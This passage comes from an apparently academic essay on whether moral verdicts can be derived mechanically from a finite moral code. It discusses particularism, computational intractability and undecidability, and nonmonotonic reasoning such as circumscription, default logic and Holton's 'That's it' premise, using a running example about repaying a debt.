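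Supervenience alone gives us no reason to expect that a short rule could summarize the table of verdicts. With thirty yes-or-no facts, the table has 2³⁰ rows, and each row could have either of two verdicts, so there are 2 to the power of 1,073,741,824 possible tables. An alphabet of 64 characters allows only about 2 to the power of 6,000,000 rules of up to a million characters, so almost none of the possible tables can be summarized by a rule that short. If morality can be, the reason must be something about morality other than supervenience.

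### McDowell's case against a moral code

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argued that morality has no such code. He began with what a virtuous person knows. A kind person notices when a situation calls for kindness, and acts for that reason. But being gentle with people's feelings isn't enough, because sometimes one person's right to something is what matters, even if another person will be upset. A truly kind person must therefore also recognise what fairness requires. The same reasoning applies to the other virtues. If McDowell is right, nobody can complete a code for kindness without also working out the rest of morality.

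McDowell doubted that we could treat her knowledge as a stock of general principles and explain each of her judgements by a syllogism like Prior's, with a principle as one premise and the facts as the other. This would work only if someone could codify her views about how to behave, which he thought quite implausible for any reasonably adult outlook. Like Aristotle, he held that the best generalisations about conduct are true only for the most part. However carefully a person drew up her code, there would be cases in which applying it mechanically struck her as wrong. She needn't have changed her mind, because the code might never have captured what she thought.

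McDowell expected resistance from people who assume that anyone who acts consistently must be following a principle that somebody could state. He answered them with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits "add 2", but it also fits "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". However long someone continues the series correctly, we never have proof of an inner mechanism that will make him go on doing so. If we don't need such a mechanism to make sense of consistency in arithmetic, we shouldn't insist on one in ethics.

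This removes one reason for thinking there must be a moral code, but it isn't evidence that there is none. Arithmetic has a code, and a pocket calculator can add 2 to 1000 regardless of what the pupil is thinking. McDowell's case against a moral code therefore rests on his prediction that awkward cases will always turn up.

History gives the prediction some support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that particularists point to centuries in which brilliant philosophers have searched for moral principles without finding any that won wide agreement. But we would expect the same history if there were a long code that nobody had finished. McDowell was also writing about what a virtuous person knows, whereas a formal system that only had to derive the right verdicts could use rules that no virtuous person would recognise.

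The course handout *Virtue and reason III* (2019) summarises an argument in which McDowell also appealed to hard cases. Two people agree on the facts but disagree about what to do, and when they run out of reasons, one of them can only say "you just don't see it". If moral verdicts followed from principles by deduction, both could in theory work out the answer, and the case wouldn't really be hard. Since some cases really are hard, perhaps moral reasoning isn't deduction.

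But deduction can be very hard. The rules of chess fit on a page or two, and together with a position, they determine whether White can force a win. Grandmasters can still disagree about the position, and one of them may well say "you just don't see it". So a complete moral code could still leave hard cases.

### Learning to use the word "right"

Jackson, Pettit and Smith support their third step, that the complete descriptions of right acts have something in common, by pointing out that people can use moral words. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* opens with a person who learns that an act broke a promise and judges that it was wrong. She then learns that it saved a life, and decides that it was right. When she learns that many more people died as a result, she decides again that it was wrong. She receives only descriptive information, and each time she knows how to use it to judge the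 act.

People can do this in cases they have never met, although they learned the word "right" from a limited number of examples and the possible right acts are unlimited. Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that people must have grasped something that right acts have in common. Otherwise nobody would be competent with the word, which is absurd.

Dancy answered that we can learn a word without finding anything common to all the things it covers. According to prototype theory, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch advanced in the 1970s, we learn the typical features of birds, such as flying and having feathers and wings. Penguins can't fly and some chicks have no feathers, but they have enough of the typical features to count as birds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether "right" works this way. A particularist could support Dancy by saying that killing, stealing and lying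 are sometimes right, and seem to have nothing in common with saving a drowning child.

Birds are an awkward example for Dancy because they do have something in common, which is descent from the same ancestral species. People can learn the word "bird" without knowing this. They might likewise learn "right" from typical cases even if all right acts share some feature that few have noticed.

A designer could also turn a prototype into a rule. Suppose that right acts have five typical features, and that an act is right if it has at least three of them. No single feature would then be common to all right acts, yet the rule fits on one line and any computer could apply it. So even if Dancy is right about how we learn moral words, morality could still be codifiable. He would presumably reply that no fixed tally will work because what a feature counts for varies with the context, but this reply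 depends on his holism about reasons, not on prototypes.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument also has a gap. It gives us reason to think that people have learned some pattern, but not that anyone can state it. Most of us can recognise a friend's face, or hear that a sentence in our own language is ungrammatical, without being able to say how. The pattern would also explain only which acts people *call* right. It would give us a code for which acts *are* right only if competent speakers made no systematic moral mistakes, and many competent speakers once approved of slavery.

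### From the words of the description to the words of the rule

Suppose that there is a finite moral code and that Carl has it. Many people who believe in moral principles would still deny that he can apply them automatically. In describing the traditional idea of a person of principle, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that applying principles is "far from mechanical", because it takes judgement to see whether a principle applies and what it requires. Generalists think that morality is best understood in terms of principles (*Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016). Chappell (2005), in *Ethics without Principles*, a review of Dancy's book of that name, complains that particularists too often accuse generalists of denying that applying principles takes judgement. Generalists could therefore win the debate about principles without giving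 us a formal system.

Väyrynen illustrates the need for judgement with an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Does a Jeep that is part of a war memorial count as a vehicle under the rule "No vehicles in the park"? A complete description of the Jeep would include its weight, the position of every bolt and whether the engine runs, but these facts don't settle the question if we are unsure what "vehicle" covers.

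Carl's rule has an exception for creditors who will use the money to hurt someone. If Dora means to have her former husband beaten up, the exception clearly applies. But if she wants to hire a lawyer and sue him over the house, Carl might know exactly what will happen and how miserable the man will be, and still not know whether this counts as hurting him. Carl needs further rules to connect the words in the description to the words in the moral code.

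The word "debt" raises a related difficulty. If a debt is by definition something one ought to repay, then "Carl has a debt" already contains an "ought" and doesn't belong in a description free of moral facts. Reid held that the will to become bound is essential to a contract, and Prior thought this departed from Reid's own view that facts and duties are separate. To be safe, the description should include only the facts that Dora handed Carl two hundred pounds and that he spoke certain words. The moral code would then have to start from those facts.

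A designer can avoid these difficulties by stipulating, for instance, that "hurt" means physical injury. The system will then derive a verdict about the lawsuit without anyone's judgement. But someone had to use moral judgement to choose the definition, and may have chosen badly.

### What an algorithm can decide

Suppose Carl has a complete description, a true and finite moral code, and definitions that connect the two. "Automatically" could then mean that an algorithm, a list of exact instructions that a machine can follow, will find the verdict. A yes-or-no problem is *decidable* if some algorithm stops with the correct answer in every case.

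*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) reviews what logicians know about this. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no algorithm can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is valid. First-order logic is the logic of "all" and "some" in which we wrote the debt rules. A machine can list all possible proofs one after another, so if a verdict follows from some premises, the machine will eventually find a proof. If the verdict doesn't follow, the machine may search forever, and there is no general way to tell during the search whether it will find a proof.

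A complete description and a complete code would remove the obstacle of undecidability. If together they settle whether Carl ought to pay, then either "he ought to" or "it is not the case that he ought to" follows from them. Provided the premises are consistent and the machine can list them, it can search for a proof of each at the same time, and one of the searches will succeed. Undecidability is therefore a problem mainly for reasoners whose premises leave some questions open.

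Some logical systems are decidable. Truth tables decide propositional logic. If Carl has only fifty debts, we can replace a rule about all of them with fifty separate sentences and treat those as propositional. The basic modal logics, to which standard deontic logic is closely related, are decidable too. But working out whether a conclusion follows can still take a very long time.

### How long the derivation would take

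Stenseke explains the problem of time with a salad bar. If the taste of a salad were just the sum of the tastes of its ingredients, you could go along the bar once and take everything you like. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious and horrible together, so to be sure of the best salad you have to consider every combination. Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 salads, and at one a second it would take you 34 years to imagine them all. At a billion a second, fifty ingredients would take thirteen days, sixty would take about 37 years and ninety about 39 billion years. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years for sixty, which must be a slip.)

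Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³, and *intractable* if the number grows faster than that, as 2ⁿ does. If the number of steps grows as 2ⁿ, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more ingredients in the same time.

Many moral problems are like the salad bar. Someone distributing money among thirty aid projects can't add up their separate merits, because a clinic may do little good without a road. Stenseke looked at problems that arise in three kinds of moral theory and found that most of them are intractable, at least if the agent has to find the best solution:

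- *Theories about consequences.* The number of possible plans explodes as the number of actions grows. Working out what causes what, and acting when one can see only part of the situation, are also intractable in general.
- *Theories about rules.* One way to model a rule that everyone could follow is as a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody would gain by changing theirs alone. Mathematicians believe that finding any such equilibrium is intractable in general, and finding one that gives people the greatest total benefit is at least as hard.
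- *Theories about virtue.* Stenseke treats becoming virtuous as learning from examples, which also leads to intractable problems.

Deontic logic has similar difficulties. For several of the basic modal logics, deciding whether a formula is valid is "PSPACE-complete", meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. As far as anyone knows, it can take exponential time. Stenseke mentions one tractable deontic logic, but it can express only simple facts, their negations, and obligations and permissions about them.

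He concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This seems right if a perfect machine has to find the best act in every case within a reasonable time, though many of the results depend on the unproven but widely held conjecture that certain problems have no fast solution. These results also concern the worst case, and a program may quickly solve most cases that arise in practice. If human brains can't solve intractable problems either, perfect moral people are impossible for the same reason.

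Intractability also matters much more for some kinds of moral reasoning than for others. Unlike in the salad bar example, each exception added to Carl's rule about debts gives him only one more fact to check. A complete description even makes some of the logic easier. Stenseke notes that checking whether a modal formula is true at a given point in a fully specified structure takes time proportional to the problem's size, although deciding whether the same formula is valid can be intractable. But a complete description of the world would be so large that even reading it once would take too long.

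### The argument from the halting problem

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) reaches a stronger conclusion from another of Turing's theorems. The *halting problem* is the task of determining, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a checking program could always do this correctly, someone could write a second program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "loops". The checker would be wrong about this second program, so no checker can always be correct.

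Passamonti imagines a military drone on its way to bomb enemy aircraft at a base. Its commitments, learned from data, are to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. Just before the strike it detects civilians near the target, apparently human shields, and has to decide whether to abort. If its calculation never ends, the drone will bomb the base without having decided to. Passamonti argues from Turing's theorem that no "Moral Checking Machine" could guarantee in advance that the drone will reach a decision. He concludes that a machine of this kind can't be a moral agent, because a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances.

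He limits the argument to machines that infer their moral principles from examples, because nobody can inspect what such a machine has learned. He leaves open whether it also applies to machines whose designers write the rules. He also accepts that the drone may be able to compute many of its decisions.

The argument doesn't work even for the machines Passamonti has in mind. Turing proved that no single checker can correctly determine whether every program stops, but we can still know that a particular program always does. Passamonti gives the example of finding the prime numbers between 1 and 1000. A program can do this by testing each number against the smaller ones, and we can see that it will finish. A learned program that always does a fixed number of multiplications and additions before giving its answer will also stop, even if nobody understands why it gives that answer.

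Every real computer also has a finite memory. If it receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will loop for ever. So in principle we can find out whether its program halts by running it until it stops or repeats a state. This is hopeless in practice for most programs, since even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states. A problem that is undecidable in general can therefore be decidable in every bounded case and still be intractable.

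The drone's designers don't need to solve that problem either. They can add a timer that aborts the mission if the moral calculation hasn't finished within two seconds. The drone will then always either bomb the base or abort in time, whether or not the calculation finishes. Passamonti's drone bombs the base by default only because he describes it that way. A human operator who freezes at the controls would need a default too, and someone has to choose it beforehand.

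## Can a conclusion be drawn from an incomplete description?

Computer scientists who wanted machines to reason about everyday life ran into the completeness requirement early on, because a program that could act only on a complete description of its surroundings would never act. In *Situations, Actions, and Causal Laws*, the American computer scientist John McCarthy (1963) defined a situation as the complete state of affairs at some instant. He remarked that "we can never describe a situation completely", and so he included no notation for complete descriptions in his formal language.

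The language has names for situations instead. For a situation s, raining(s) means that it is raining in s, and at(I, home)(s) means that I am at home in s. The name s stands for the whole situation even if we state only two facts about it, much as "Dora" stands for a whole woman even if Carl knows only a few things about her. General laws can then apply to complete situations without describing them. One of McCarthy's laws is that in any situation, a person who is outside while it is raining will get wet. To apply it to Anna, we need to know only that she is a person, that she is outside and that it is raining.

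McCarthy's main example is a monkey in a room with a box in the corner and bananas hanging out of reach. He wrote down seven statements about the room and about the effects of moving, climbing and reaching. From these and his general axioms he derived that the monkey can get the bananas. The derivation doesn't include the weight of the box or whether somebody has nailed it to the floor. Neither is needed, because one of the seven statements is that the monkey can move the box to any place, and that is true only if nothing prevents the monkey from moving it.

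McCarthy had nearly finished this memo when he came across a paper by Prior on the logic of tense. He noticed that his operator "cause", which means that a situation will lead to one of a certain kind, obeys Prior's axioms for "it will be the case". But he rejected the axioms that connect the future with the past, because in his system they would imply that whatever happens was always inevitable.

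McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished two ways a representation of the world can be adequate. It is metaphysically adequate if the world could have that form. It is epistemologically adequate if a person or machine can use it in practice to express the facts they have. Physicists explain the behaviour of gases by treating a gas as a vast number of moving particles, but they never find out the position of even one molecule in a particular sample. They know the sample's pressure and temperature. Similarly, a language for complete descriptions would be metaphysically adequate, but Carl couldn't use it to say that his debt falls due today.

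McCarthy and Hayes also defined a program as having enough information to solve a problem if its sentences logically imply that some strategy will solve it. By this standard, a program might need only three sentences, provided its general laws are true. But McCarthy's law about rain is false, because some people carry umbrellas.

### Rules with exceptions

The obvious way to write a rule is with the logician's "if", which makes a conditional true whenever its "if" part is false or its "then" part is true. In 1954 Prior showed that this "if" causes trouble in the logic of duty. McNamara (2006), in *The Paradox of Derived Obligation/Commitment*, illustrates the problem with the claim that Bob's promise to meet you commits him to meeting you. Let p be "Bob promises to meet you" and m be "Bob meets you". We can write the commitment in two ways, and both go wrong:

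- p → Om is true whenever p is false. Since Carl isn't standing on his head, it would follow that standing on his head commits him to giving Dora his house.
- O(p → m), von Wright's version, is true whenever p is forbidden. If Carl ought not to steal Dora's bicycle, it would follow that stealing it commits him to stealing her car as well.

Von Wright's version follows from standard deontic logic, which makes every logical truth obligatory. Since ¬p → (p → m) is a logical truth, O(¬p → (p → m)) holds. The axiom that distributes O over conditionals then gives O¬p → O(p → m).

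Another defect of the logician's "if" matters more for the completeness requirement. Let d be "the debt falls due today", h be "Dora will use the money to hurt someone" and o be "Carl ought to pay her today". From d → o we can derive (d ∧ h) → o, and we could replace h with any other sentence, so a rule of this form allows no exceptions.

We can write exceptions into the "if" part, but we may never finish. In 1982 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky argued that logic was unsuited to common sense because a rule like "birds can fly" has exceptions for ostriches, dead birds and whatever else anyone might think of. McCarthy drafted a reply, *A Bird Can Fly* (1982). Moral rules raise the same worry. In *Moral Generalism* (2006), Väyrynen thinks we may be unable to state the exceptions to a moral principle in a finite and manageable form. He also rejects the short alternative, "if the debt falls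 due and conditions are suitable", because it gives us no idea which conditions are suitable.

Even a finite list is awkward. If Carl's rule is (d ∧ ¬h) → o, and he has never wondered what Dora will do with the money, he doesn't have ¬h as a premise, so he can't derive o.

A two-place operator like the one we tried on the miners also avoids the defect. "Carl ought to pay, given that the debt falls due" doesn't entail "Carl ought to pay, given that the debt falls due and Dora will use the money to hurt someone". But now Carl can't infer that he ought to pay just because the debt falls due. Something else may also be true, so he would have to add that nothing else matters.

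### Assuming that nothing else is true

The simplest way to add this is the *closed-world assumption*, which treats a simple statement as false if it doesn't follow from what is on record. We rely on it when we conclude that there is no train at 3.15 because the timetable doesn't list one. Suppose that Carl has recorded only d and the rule (d ∧ ¬h) → o, and that he applies the assumption to facts such as h but not to duties. Since h doesn't follow from his records, he can assume ¬h and derive o. If he later records h, he can no longer assume ¬h or derive o.

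Carl has to exclude duties from the assumption because o, like h, doesn't follow from d and the rule alone. If the assumption made both h and o false, it would contradict his records, since the rule amounts to "if the debt falls due, then either Dora will use the money to hurt someone or Carl ought to pay". Any "or" in the records can cause the same problem. The rescuers know that the miners are in shaft A or in shaft B, but neither "they are in A" nor "they are in B" follows from this, so the assumption makes both false and contradicts the records. The assumption's reliability also depends on how complete the records are. Nobody has tried to list everything that Dora intends, whereas railway companies do try to list every train.

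In *Circumscription*, McCarthy (1980) proposed a more careful method. He observed that people must often jump to the conclusion that the only things with some property are those they can show to have it. To *circumscribe* a property is to consider only the interpretations in which as few things as possible have it. More exactly, an interpretation that makes the premises true is minimal if no comparable interpretation makes them true while giving the property to only some of the same things and to nothing else. A conclusion follows by circumscription if it is true in every minimal interpretation.

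Suppose we circumscribe "contains miners". The rescuers' premise allows A alone to contain miners, or B alone, or both. Only the interpretations in which a single shaft contains miners are minimal, so we can conclude that exactly one shaft does, but not which one. This result is sensible and consistent with what the rescuers know.

McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, applied the method to abnormality. Let ab mean that something about Carl's debt is abnormal. His premises are d, (d ∧ ¬ab) → o, and h → ab. They leave five possibilities:

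| Is the debt abnormal? | Will Dora hurt someone? | Ought Carl to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes |
| yes | no | yes |
| yes | no | no |
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no |

The debt is normal in only one of these rows, and in that row Carl ought to pay, so o follows by circumscription. If he learns that Dora will hurt someone, only the last two rows remain. The debt is abnormal in both, and he ought to pay in only one of them, so o no longer follows.

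For this to work, the designer has to let the answers about Dora and about paying vary when comparing interpretations. If the answer about Dora were fixed, the rows in which she hurts someone would count as minimal too, and Carl couldn't conclude anything. But when it varies, Carl also concludes, oddly, that Dora will hurt nobody, although he has no evidence about her plans. *Circumscription* presents such conclusions as conjectures that the stated facts include all the relevant ones. A program could act on the conjecture at once or first look for facts that might overturn it.

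### Carl's debt in default logic

The Canadian computer scientist Raymond Reiter built the assumption into the rules of inference. In *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, Reiter (1979) wanted a logic for "incompletely specified worlds". He held that the conclusions people draw by default are best viewed as beliefs, which they may change or give up because of later observations.

A *default rule* has the form

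α : β₁, …, βₙ / γ.

*Reiter's logic for default reasoning*, a set of lecture slides, calls α the prerequisite, the βs the justifications and γ the consequent. If we accept α, and nothing we accept contradicts any of the βs, we may conclude γ. TU Dresden's *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017) gives the example bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x), which lets us conclude that x flies if x is a bird and nothing we accept implies that x doesn't fly.

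A default theory consists of a set of facts F and a set of default rules D. An *extension*, E, is a set of beliefs that someone with this theory could reasonably hold. We build it in steps, starting with E₀ = F. At each later step we add everything that follows logically from the step before. We also add the consequent of every default rule whose prerequisite we have already reached and whose justifications E doesn't contradict. E has to be the union of all the steps. Since E appears in its own definition, we have to guess E and then check that the construction produces it.

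Suppose that Carl has no direct knowledge of Dora's plans. Let t be "a friend tells Carl that Dora will use the money to have her former husband beaten up". Carl has three default rules:

1. d : o, ¬h / o. If a debt falls due today, he ought to pay it, unless something he accepts implies otherwise or implies that the creditor will use the money to hurt someone.
2. t : h / h. What his friend tells him is true, unless something he accepts implies otherwise.
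3. h : ¬o / ¬o. If the creditor will use the money to hurt someone, it is not the case that he ought to pay, unless something he accepts implies that he ought to.

At breakfast Carl knows only that the debt falls due today, so F is {d}. Let E contain d, o and whatever follows from them. The first rule applies, because d is a fact and E contains neither ¬o nor h. The other two rules don't apply, because E contains neither t nor h. The construction therefore produces E again, and Carl concludes that he ought to pay.

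At eleven the friend phones, and F becomes {d, t}. The second rule adds h to E, because nothing contradicts it. But h contradicts one of the first rule's justifications, so Carl can no longer use that rule to derive o. He derives ¬o from the third rule instead.

At three he learns that the friend had overheard Dora rehearsing a play, and that she means to spend the money on a boiler. F becomes {d, t, ¬h}. The second rule no longer applies, so h is not in E, and o follows again from the first rule.

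| Time | Facts | Conclusions by default | Ought Carl to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | d | o | yes |
| Eleven | d, t | h, ¬o | no |
| Three | d, t, ¬h | o | yes |

There is only one extension at each stage, so there is only one verdict. Carl also never gives up a fact, so his friend's phone call is still on the list at three. In a monotonic logic, if d and his rules had been enough for o at breakfast, o would still have followed at eleven. Default logic requires only that nothing Carl accepts at breakfast implies that Dora will hurt somebody, whereas circumscription would lead him to conclude that she will hurt nobody. He therefore has to check his own beliefs, which is easier than checking what will happen in the world.

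But to apply his first rule, Carl has to establish that h does not follow from what he accepts. Truth tables are enough for this search here, but first-order logic is undecidable, so no algorithm can do it there in every case.

Some default theories also have no extension. An example is a theory whose only rule is "if nothing implies that Carl ought to pay, conclude that he ought to pay". Drawing the conclusion removes the only ground for it. Nobody would write that rule on purpose, but several sensible rules may together have the same effect.

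### Reasons as defaults

Other theories have more than one extension. Suppose Anna has one default rule for returning borrowed cars and another for driving people to hospital in an emergency, and she knows that she can't have an actual duty to do both. Whichever rule she applies first, its conclusion blocks the other. So in one extension she ought to return the car and in another she ought to drive her neighbour to hospital, and Reiter's definition doesn't favour either.

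The American philosopher John Horty added priorities to default rules, which provide reasons in his theory. *The Logic of Reasons*, a chapter he wrote with Shyam Nair, describes the theory as an adaptation of Reiter's logic. In *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) and a later book, Horty (2012), he used it to explain how reasons support conclusions about what to do. In outline, a default rule is triggered when a person accepts its prerequisite, which is then a reason for the consequent. A triggered rule is defeated if a triggered rule of higher priority supports an incompatible conclusion. The person draws the conclusions of the triggered rules that are not defeated.

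If the rule about emergencies has higher priority, Anna concludes only that she ought to drive to the hospital. Her promise still triggers the rule about promises, so it is still a reason to return the car, as Ross thought. If Ben had threatened her to get the promise, a further rule could take the rule about promises out of consideration, and she would have no reason to return the car. Horty's theory can therefore distinguish a defeater that overrides a reason from one that cancels it.

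Anna can also infer the priorities by default. She might assume that medical emergencies outrank punctuality, then withdraw that assumption when she learns that her neighbour has only sprained an ankle and that Ben needs the car at noon to take insulin to his mother.

Horty applied his theory to Dancy's argument from the holism of reasons to particularism. Dancy's example is a woman who believes that a drug has switched red and blue for her. In default logic, her belief can switch off the rule "if it looks red, it is red" and trigger the rule "if it looks red, it is blue". The same appearance then supports different conclusions in different contexts, although the rules never change. Schroeder (2007), in *A Matter of Principle*, argues that on this theory claims about reasons vary with context because each is a generalisation that sums up the effects of all the defaults. A particularist can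 still answer that no finite set of defaults is enough.

### "That's it"

The philosopher Richard Holton accepted that answer and still thought that every true moral verdict could follow from principles by ordinary deduction. In his half of the symposium *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton, 2002), he discussed what he called the supersession argument, which starts from the claim that, for any act and any principle about it, we can think of a further feature that would reverse the verdict. Since deduction is monotonic, it seems that no valid argument could have led from the principle to the verdict.

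Holton replied that these further features are usually just hypothetical. If Dora were planning an assault, Carl would not have to pay her, but if she isn't, why should it matter? Carl needs a premise saying that nothing of the kind is actually so. Holton called it "That's it". Applied to Carl's debt, the argument is:

- This debt falls due today.
- If any debt falls due today, and that's it, one ought to pay it today.
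- That's it.
- So one ought to pay this debt today.

"That's it" means that no true moral principle and true non-moral facts supersede those in the argument. One principle and its facts supersede another if its facts entail the other's facts but not the other way round, and its verdict is incompatible with the other's. Suppose Dora does plan to have her former husband beaten up. Then we can give a second argument:

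- This debt falls due today, and the creditor will use the money to hurt someone.
- If any debt falls due today, the creditor will use the money to hurt someone, and that's it, one need not pay it today.
- That's it.
- So one need not pay this debt today.

Both arguments are valid, but they can't both be sound. If all the premises of the second are true, the premise "That's it" in the first is false. So when Carl learns about the plan, he finds that he was wrong about one of his premises. He doesn't have to change his logic, though he would with defaults.

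Holton called his position principled particularism. He held that every true verdict follows from the facts and some finite set of true principles, but that no single finite set yields them all. He compared ethics with arithmetic, where Kurt Gödel proved that no finite set of axioms yields every truth, although each truth follows from some axioms.

Holton pointed out that holism alone doesn't show that ethics is like this. Lime can be good for one compost heap and bad for another, depending on how acidic the heap already is, yet a few principles about worms cover all the cases. Particularists also need to claim that there are infinitely many relevant considerations.

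The "That's it" premise doesn't make moral arguments trivial by making them all valid, since we can't use it to pass from "you ought to pay" to "you ought not to". But Holton reports a harder objection, which he credits to Timothy Williamson. Take the bad principle "if any debt falls due today, and that's it, one ought not to pay it". To show that it is false, we need a debt due today for which "That's it" is true and which one ought to pay. But we can always supersede an argument that uses this principle with one that uses a good principle and adds "and grass is green" to the facts. The new facts entail the original ones, but not the other way round, and the verdicts conflict. So "That's it" is false in every argument that uses the bad principle, and the principle is true because it has no counterexample.

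Holton answers that a principle with an unnecessary clause isn't a moral principle, though he admits that it isn't obvious how to work out the details. A person can see that grass is irrelevant, but a formal system would need an exact test for unnecessary clauses.

He also has an argument about the completeness requirement. In his example, a woman always seeks out the most powerful guest at a party. A list of guests and their influence isn't enough to tell her whom to approach, because she also needs to know that nobody else is there. Likewise, a utilitarian who has listed the pleasures and pains that each act would cause must add that there are no others. Holton thinks that even if you listed every non-moral fact, you would still need the premise that these were all the facts.

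Completing the description therefore doesn't remove the need for a closure premise. Carl needs one whether he has listed three facts or all of them, unless the list already includes the statement that it is complete. A longer list may give him better evidence for the premise, but it doesn't replace the premise.

### Default principles and hedged principles

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reject particularism, including Holton's kind. One of the "default principles" in their book *Principled Ethics* (2006), quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is that if an act would be pleasant, that fact is a reason to do it unless another feature of the situation explains why it is not. In Carl's case, the relevant fact would be that paying Dora settles a debt due today.

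The closure clause covers less here than in Holton's version. It concerns only what might stop a fact from being a reason, and the principle lets Carl conclude only that he has a reason to pay. To conclude that he ought to pay, he would need the further premise that nothing outweighs that reason. But the clause doesn't refer to the argument in which it appears, so the principle, unlike Holton's, can be true or false outside an argument.

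Schroeder says that McKeever and Ridge argue that we must have access to hedged principles, because otherwise we couldn't be justified in judging an act from a finite description. He doubts this, because someone who has seen a hundred white swans may be justified in concluding that all swans are white, whether or not there is a true hedged principle that, other things being equal, a hundred white swans make the rest white.

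McKeever and Ridge also think that we can eventually remove the hedges, because a wise person could judge new cases correctly only if the number of reasons and defeaters to check were manageable. Schroeder objects that McKeever and Ridge allow almost anything to be evidence for almost anything else, yet people still know things. If McKeever and Ridge are right, Carl's rule will eventually need only a list of exceptions and no closure clause.

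They nevertheless deny that principles could give correct verdicts mechanically in every case. The reviewer asks why they don't consider algorithms with built-in exit clauses, which might work in a reasonably large number of cases. Carl's default rules are a small example.

Väyrynen's hedged principles refer to whatever makes a consideration matter. He assumes that if a promise gives someone a reason, something must explain why it does. Perhaps keeping promises sustains a useful institution or respects expectations the promiser has created. He calls whichever relation explains this the *designated relation*. His principle about promises is that any act one has promised to do is prima facie right because one promised it, provided the act stands in the designated relation.

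Suppose Mark manipulates Hannah into promising never to speak badly of him, however he treats her. If promises matter because keeping them sustains a useful institution, Hannah may have no reason to keep this one, since the institution would suffer if manipulators could use it to bind their victims. So the explanation of why promises usually give reasons also explains why this one doesn't. With that explanation, we don't have to list manipulation as an exception in advance, and we can recognise exceptions that nobody has thought of before.

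The method is less helpful with Carl. If debts matter because repaying them makes people willing to lend, paying Dora still serves that purpose, whatever she does with the money. Carl has a reason to pay and a stronger reason not to, and the hedged principle about debts covers only the first. To apply that principle, he would also have to know why debts matter, and moral theories disagree about that.

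### The price of doing without a complete description

Each method lets a reasoner reach a conclusion from a few facts, at some cost:

| Method | What the reasoner relies on instead | What it concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-world assumption | Whatever doesn't follow from the records is false | Gaps in the records become denials |
| Circumscription | As little as possible is abnormal | Conclusions are conjectures, and a designer decides what counts as abnormal |
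| Default rules | Nothing accepted contradicts the justifications | New facts may remove conclusions, and there may be no extension or several |
| Defaults with priorities | No stronger rule defeats this one | Someone has to supply the rules and at least some of the priorities |
| "That's it" | No other facts and principles supersede these | We can't be certain of the premise, and the principles don't tell us how to discover verdicts |
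| Default principles | Nothing explains why this isn't a reason | The result is a reason, not yet a verdict |
| Hedged principles | The act stands in the designated relation | We need to know why the consideration matters |

A derivation therefore does not need a complete description of the situation. Carl can instead use one closure premise, which may be untrue, or one assumption, which he may have to withdraw. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm could reply that they denied only that a system of moral reasoning could be complete *and unquestionable*. Neither default logic nor Holton's argument makes Carl's verdict unquestionable. Reiter classed default conclusions as revisable beliefs from the start, and Holton thought we should be less than certain of "That's it".

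A machine can check that Carl's verdict follows from the rule, the due date and the closure premise "That's it" without any information about Dora. But the derivation doesn't show whether "That's it" is true. Carl needs another reason to believe it, and so would a machine that worked without him.

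## How can a reasoner tell which facts may be left out?

Carl can have good evidence for "That's it" without checking everything. Suppose that for one debt in twenty, something outweighs the reason to pay, and that a few phone calls would reveal it in four cases out of five. Of 1,000 debts, 50 are then exceptions. The calls reveal 40 of them, which leaves 10 exceptions among the 960 debts that seem ordinary. So if Carl makes the calls and finds nothing of the kind, the chance that something outweighs his reason to pay falls from 5% to about 1%.

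This assumes that Carl rings the right people and would recognise an awkward fact if he heard one. He rings Dora's friends, not the weather service in Lisbon. He attends to the facts that might matter without first going through all the others, and it isn't obvious how he does this or how a machine could.

### Two frame problems

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm think that "the frame problem" forces engineers to settle for a restricted domain. They don't define the term, which has two meanings.

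McCarthy and Hayes introduced the term "frame problem" in 1969 for a difficulty in describing actions. Suppose a program keeps track of Anna's morning. Driving her neighbour to the hospital changes where the two of them and the car are. It doesn't change the colour of the car, Ben's address or the fact that she promised to be back at noon. But in ordinary logic, the program can't infer that any of these stays the same unless it has a sentence for it. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 kinds of fact, the designer might have to write nearly 100,000 such sentences.

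One solution is to write a single rule for each kind of fact, covering everything that can bring it about or end it. For promises, the rule might be:

> A promise is in force after an action if and only if the action was making the promise, or the promise was already in force and the action neither fulfilled nor cancelled it.

Driving to the hospital neither fulfils nor cancels Anna's promise, so the promise is still in force when she arrives. The designer needs 1,000 rules instead of 100,000 sentences. Reiter published a general method of this kind in 1991. It works well when the designer knows exactly what each action does, and less well when actions have indirect effects that are hard to list. It also depends on a closure premise, because "if and only if" implies that only fulfilling or cancelling a promise can end it.

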